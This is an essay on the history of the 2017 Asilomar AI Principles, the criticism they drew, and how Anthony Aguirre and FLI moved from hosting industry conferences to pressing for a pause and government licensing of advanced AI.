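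The principle called "importance" says that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". FLI quoted it six years later in the pause letter. It is hard to say what "commensurate" means, a problem Lin raised about the next principle, on catastrophic risks, which uses the same word. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of 0.000001 percent. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected number of deaths would be 75. A planner who considered only the probability would ignore it, one who considered only the damage would spend almost anything to prevent it, and one who multiplied the two would treat it like an accident that killed 75 people. If the planner also counted all the people who might live in future, the expected loss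 could become enormous, and Lin worried that such large numbers would "break the math".

The principle on recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, also covers self-replication, because the number of copies can grow as fast as ability. A program that doubled its copies every day would have over a billion after 30 days. Systems designed to do either in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", whereas most of the other principles use only "should". The principle does not ban such systems or specify the measures, however. Taken literally, it also leaves out a system that learns to improve itself without being designed to.

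The last principle, on the common good, is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone rather than one country or organization. It does not specify who should judge whether a project meets this test. Lin thought it might be the most ambitious of the 23, because people would first have to find ethical values they all shared.

### Who signed

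GeekWire counted more than 800 signatories to the principles in late January 2017, and CSER (2017) reported over 1,500 on 31 January. When Gizmodo published its article shortly afterwards, there were nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. FLI's website showed 5,720 in April 2026.

The signatories included Hassabis of DeepMind; Musk, who had helped to create OpenAI in 2015; Bengio, head of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms; Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research; and Hawking. The principles were voluntary, and Gizmodo noted that developers could break them without consequences. Lin replied that norms can work without legal force. He said the United States had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but followed the ban in practice, because breaking such a strong norm would have harmed it.

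A resolution proposed in California's legislature in June 2023 endorsed all 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The resolution did not create enforceable duties.

### Objections to the principles and the process

Alexander enjoyed the conference but thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", and he found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. His own table had a good discussion led by a Harvard philosophy professor, but he heard that people at other tables rolled their eyes or "did everything short of come to blows". People rarely argue that fiercely over platitudes, so some of the drafts must have touched on real disagreements. The 90% rule would then have removed the most divisive versions, which may be why the published list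 looks blander than the debates behind it.

Alexander also suspected that some of the agreement at Asilomar was only apparent, though he was writing about the value of alignment research, not the principles. A speaker had described a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret, for fear of his professor, and later learned that the professor was doing the same. When prestigious people praised such research in public and the audience applauded, everyone could see that it was acceptable. Alexander wrote that this worked "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He considered this a success, since researchers who had kept quiet only because they thought they were alone could now speak up. The same doubt could apply to the signatures, but the survey percentages are better evidence because FLI asked about each principle separately.

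Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and attended the Puerto Rico conference, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he objected that they required transparency only when AI caused harm or helped decide court cases. He wanted developers to tell the public what every advanced system was for and how it worked. Free internet services already earned money from clients who paid to place persuasive messages in them, and he expected far more capable machines to manipulate opinion without anyone noticing. He argued that a right to control one's own data would not help people who did not know what a company was doing with it. He answered the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI by saying that they would still need data and large computing resources, and that governments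 could detect their use of both.

Hibbard pointed out that he and two colleagues, Ben Goertzel and David Hanson, had argued for such transparency in 2016, and that FLI had invited none of them to Asilomar. He thought they could have made the case for a strong transparency principle there. They might well have failed, because at least 20 of the speakers worked for companies and laboratories such as Google, IBM and OpenAI, and about 17 objectors could have blocked a principle that exposed trade secrets. FLI does not seem to have answered him directly, although it set up web pages where people could discuss and disagree with the principles.

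Blue and Hogan, writing in the Journal of Digital Social Research, objected to the whole procedure. They argued that FLI had used the 1975 model to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and that it had excluded the public and strengthened industry's control over how society governs AI. Some of their evidence is wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on FLI's list, and they list Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, as absent, although she is in the group photograph. They also describe the conference as focused on existential risks, but superintelligence took up one of its four main sessions, and only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues.

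Blue and Hogan's complaint about who took part is stronger, and the correct attendance figure strengthens it further. About 160 invited people, many with a financial stake in AI, settled principles meant to benefit all humanity. Aguirre told Gizmodo that FLI wanted "a very diverse set of stakeholders" to take part, but also wanted to rely on what AI developers knew about the systems they were building. Blue and Hogan think developers should not have so much influence over the rules for their own products. They cite Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1975 effort and later warned that scientists' self-government would come too late once corporations dominated the research. Participants at a reunion 25 years after the 1975 meeting, including many of the original organizers, had already concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial interests.

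## How Aguirre has judged the conferences since

In the Future of Life Institute's end-of-year podcast *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), Aguirre called the Asilomar principles great but said that the conversation behind them "didn't really include much from people in policy". Six years later, Blue and Hogan made a broader complaint about who had been left out. They wanted the public to help decide what the principles were, while Aguirre wanted more involvement from the officials who could have put them into effect.

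He was pleased that officials had started to take an interest. California's legislature had passed a resolution endorsing the principles that year, well before the similar one proposed in 2023. Aguirre said that FLI had not lobbied for it. The legislators "came to us", feeling that they should do something about AI but not knowing what, and FLI helped them with little effort. But a legislature gives up almost nothing by endorsing principles, so the resolution is weak evidence that California would have accepted binding rules.

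In the same podcast, he used a newer FLI pledge to explain what he thought a voluntary commitment could do. Companies that signed it promised not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Most of them had never planned to, but he hoped the pledge would create a norm like the one that keeps biotech companies away from biological weapons. He also said that such goodwill was not "necessarily a substitute" for regulation. His comparison suggests why a norm against racing would be harder to keep. A biotech company loses little by staying out of biological weapons, because its customers want medicines, whereas an AI company that delays a product for more testing may lose its market.

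### Claims of influence

By the end of 2019 Aguirre was leading FLI's work on AI policy. In FLI's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), he said that several other sets of principles had followed the Asilomar ones, and that many overlapped. He thought it more important that bodies such as the OECD, the United Nations and the European Union were taking such principles seriously. In April 2021 he made a slightly stronger claim, testifying to a committee of the Vermont House of Representatives that the Asilomar principles were widely endorsed and had influenced later policy.

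The endorsements are easy to confirm, but it is hard to tell how much influence the principles had. Later authors may have borrowed from Asilomar, or they may have thought of safety, privacy and transparency themselves, as most people writing such a list would. FLI had compiled its first draft from other organizations' reports, so some of the overlap must predate the conference. There is better evidence for a smaller effect. Jared Brown, who dealt with governments for FLI, said in the 2019 podcast that the principles and the safety grants had helped him get into meetings with policymakers.

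In 2019 Aguirre also talked about a third conference, which FLI had held in Puerto Rico that January. Tegmark said it was the first in the series with many participants from China, which partly filled the gap that Alexander had noticed at Asilomar. Aguirre valued the company and the projects that people thought up there. He said some of those projects were "just sitting, gathering dust" because there were not enough people to carry them out.

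### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Aguirre helped to draft the letter and signed it. Near the start, the drafters quoted the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI and added, "Unfortunately, this level of planning and management is not happening". This is the harshest judgment of the principles' effect that Aguirre is known to have signed. The drafters blamed the laboratories, which they described as "locked in an out-of-control race", rather than the principles themselves.

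The drafters no longer relied on goodwill and called for a pause that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power. As a legal precedent, the drafters cited the OECD's AI principles rather than their own.

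They also wrote that decisions about whether to build such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In 2017 FLI had invited some of those leaders to help settle the principles, and Aguirre had defended relying on developers' knowledge.

By early May 2023 the pause letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Musk, Russell, Bengio, Tallinn and Selman. Selman had said in 2015 that an AI takeover was not much of a worry, but he may have signed because of the letter's nearer concerns, such as propaganda and lost jobs. Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles. According to *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention about the Puerto Rico conference, so had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. None of the three appears among the prominent signatories FLI listed under the pause letter.

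### What Aguirre remembered

The following month, in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *AI is moving fast enough to break things. Sound familiar?*, Joshua Brustein compared the pause letter with the cheerful documents of 2015. Aguirre told him that the mood in Puerto Rico had been positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said.

Brustein thought the danger of self-interested companies dominating AI was obvious in hindsight, yet he found no trace of it in the 2015 documents. The research-priorities letter mentioned the money to be made from AI but did not discuss what companies might do to one another, or to safety, in pursuit of it. FLI may have avoided the subject because it needed the companies' cooperation, but nobody involved has said so.

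Two years later, the Asilomar principles on race avoidance and the common good partly filled the gap. In February 2025 Aguirre told Filan that he was "quite concerned" about power collecting in a handful of AI companies, in a government, or in AI systems themselves. FLI had just invited grant applications on the concentration of power, because many people worried about it but few studied it.

In the same interview, he said that at the early meetings it was possible to get many heads of laboratories into one room and have them "smiling and agreeing with each other". That no longer really happened, because they were now "bitter rivals and at some level enemies, some of them". But researchers, non-profits and companies in general, he said, talked to one another more than they used to.

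Others who were in Puerto Rico remember it similarly. Tegmark told The Last Invention that the people who worried about AI and the people who built it had mostly not talked, and that each side thought the other crazy or reckless until they sat together over lunch and wine. Bostrom recalled "limited interaction" between the two groups, a more cautious account than Aguirre's and one consistent with the earlier AAAI panel. He had feared that the builders would unite in denying the risks, leaving the safety researchers excluded and their ideas unused.

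But people can smile without agreeing, as Alexander suspected at Asilomar. The change was also less sudden than Aguirre's before-and-after account suggests. OpenAI was already a rival to DeepMind by January 2017, when people from both came to Asilomar and signed the same list of principles. They could endorse a principle against cutting corners while competing because endorsing it did not oblige them to do anything in particular.

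The hostility has lasted. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Musk later sued it. In *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a 2026 interview on the Core Memory podcast, Altman said he was worried that Musk would drop the lawsuit before it got to court.

### Competition in 2015

Taken literally, Aguirre's remark to Brustein is wrong. Google had bought DeepMind a year before the Puerto Rico conference, and Facebook had hired LeCun in 2013 to build an AI laboratory. In the interview *Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that he and others spent 2015 discussing whether to start OpenAI, and that DeepMind "seemed like impossibly far ahead". His wording suggests that he was thinking of a race.

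His remark is much closer to the truth if he meant a race between giant companies to build and sell AGI. In 2015 AGI seemed "a pipe dream" to Altman, and none of the companies was selling anything like it. They competed mainly to hire researchers and improve narrow products. By the time Brustein was writing, Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models, Google had hurried out a chatbot in response, and Meta was giving researchers its own model, all within six months of ChatGPT's release.

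### How the race-avoidance principle fared

The race-avoidance principle is about cutting corners on safety, not about speed, so the laboratories did not break it merely by refusing to pause in 2023. How they released their products is a better test of whether they followed it.

Brustein reported several things that look like cut corners. Some of Microsoft's new products did disturbing things, such as professing love for their users. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted certain conditions, but about a week later somebody posted it on 4chan, an internet message board. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an approximation of a more advanced system for about $600.

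OpenAI said that it had vetted GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Greg Brockman, its president, defended keeping the most advanced models closed, saying that this left "some breathing room to focus on safety". But an OpenAI executive had admitted that competition also influenced what the company made public, and some academics complained that secrecy hindered independent research. Meta argued instead that letting outsiders probe its models would expose their faults.

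Some laboratories did take precautions, but each chose its own, and OpenAI and Meta disagreed about whether openness made AI safer or more dangerous. The principle presupposes safety standards that everyone can recognize, but the laboratories had none in common, so the pause letter called on them to spend the six months writing some.

Tegmark read the race-avoidance principle aloud on The Last Invention in 2025 and said it was "very depressing to look at how some of these have aged". He included the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Aguirre has been less direct. He told Filan that large companies were developing AGI in "a rather unsafe race dynamic", which the race-avoidance principle was supposed to prevent, but he did not mention the principle.

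But he has changed his mind about the remedy. In 2017 he hoped that an industry body, the Partnership on AI, might make it worthwhile for companies to share information. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he said that market forces alone would not discourage the most unsafe kinds of AI, and that the companies had become so large and powerful that governments were finding it hard to regulate them in the normal way.

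He now wants governments to license the most capable systems, with stricter requirements for more powerful ones. He told Filan that companies often test a model before releasing it, but that it is unclear what would happen if they found something dangerous. He wants a disinterested third party to do or check the tests and to approve the system before anyone can use it, much as regulators do with aircraft and drugs.

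Under a voluntary principle, a company that skips its safety tests can still launch first and win the market. If every company must pass the tests to get a licence to launch, a company gains nothing by skipping them, and each can be careful without relying on its rivals to do the same. This works only if the regulator covers every serious competitor, including those in other countries, and if the tests detect the dangers that matter.

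### Whether the conferences helped to start the race

Aguirre describes the rivalry as arising after the meetings and spoiling the mood, but the meetings may have helped to cause it.

In December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, a group of AI researchers announced OpenAI. *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) described it as a non-profit with a billion dollars in initial funding and the backing of Musk and Altman. Sutskever co-founded it and was its chief scientist. He and Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference, but Altman had not. FLI republished Fan's article on its website that month.

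The case against the conferences is that they may have encouraged people to build AGI. Before 2015, a researcher who said openly that AGI was possible risked looking foolish. FLI brought such researchers together with DeepMind's founders and some very rich men, and let all of them see that serious people took AGI seriously. It told them that AGI might be the most important invention ever, and that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Someone who accepts both statements may conclude that the work should go slowly, or equally that he should build AGI himself before somebody less careful does. Amodei's career fits the second conclusion. He spoke at Asilomar as an OpenAI researcher and later founded Anthropic, a competitor with a declared focus on safety.

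The timing fits, and Altman's memories make the argument a little stronger. He said the decision to start OpenAI was "coin flippy" and that the founders came very close to not doing it. If the decision was that close, a small influence could have settled it, and three days with DeepMind's leaders might have influenced Musk or Sutskever.

There is no evidence that the conference led to OpenAI's founding, though. According to the summary of another episode of The Last Invention, Google's purchase of DeepMind triggered it, because the founders saw Google as a monopolistic threat and wanted a counterweight. Google bought DeepMind a year before the conference, so Musk did not need to go to Puerto Rico to hear about it. Altman, who was not there, gave DeepMind's lead as a reason for hesitating and did not mention the conference. OpenAI was also not a giant company in 2015. It added a for-profit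 arm only in 2019, and the commercial race that alarmed Aguirre took off after ChatGPT, which nobody in Puerto Rico could have foreseen.

On this evidence the conference was at most a minor cause of OpenAI's founding. The broader charge that FLI helped make AGI a respectable ambition is harder to dismiss, because FLI set out to make the subject respectable. It wanted respectability for safety research but had no way to limit it to safety research. Aguirre did not discuss any of this with Filan, and he gave no sign of regretting the meetings.

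### From host to campaigner

Aguirre told Filan that FLI had begun as "a more academic group". It still funds research, but it now does much more work on policy. It took part in debates over the European Union's AI Act and gave evidence to the US Congress. Aguirre says FLI turned more strongly to advocacy with the pause letter. It had taken positions before, on autonomous and nuclear weapons, but those were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies".

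His own position has hardened as well. In 2015 he only wanted researchers to use the time before AGI arrived to make it safer, but in *Keep The Future Human* he sets out a plan to prevent anyone from building it. The change is smaller than it looks, because he did not want to stop AI development in general then and does not now. He told Clearer Thinking that he was "a super fan" of powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, because he doubts that people could keep them under control.

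In May 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Aguirre discussed a new series of essays about races to capture people's attention and attachment, to automate their work and to build superintelligence. He argued for AI tools under human control, backed by legal liability and international cooperation. The institute still describes itself as "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles", but the slogan on its home page is "Fighting for a human future", and its recent projects include a public declaration and an index of AI safety.

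This shift may be another reason the heads of the laboratories no longer gather at FLI's invitation. Aguirre attributes their absence to their rivalry, which surely explains most of it. But they could accept more easily when their host wanted to pay for research than they could now that he wants governments to stop them from building AGI.
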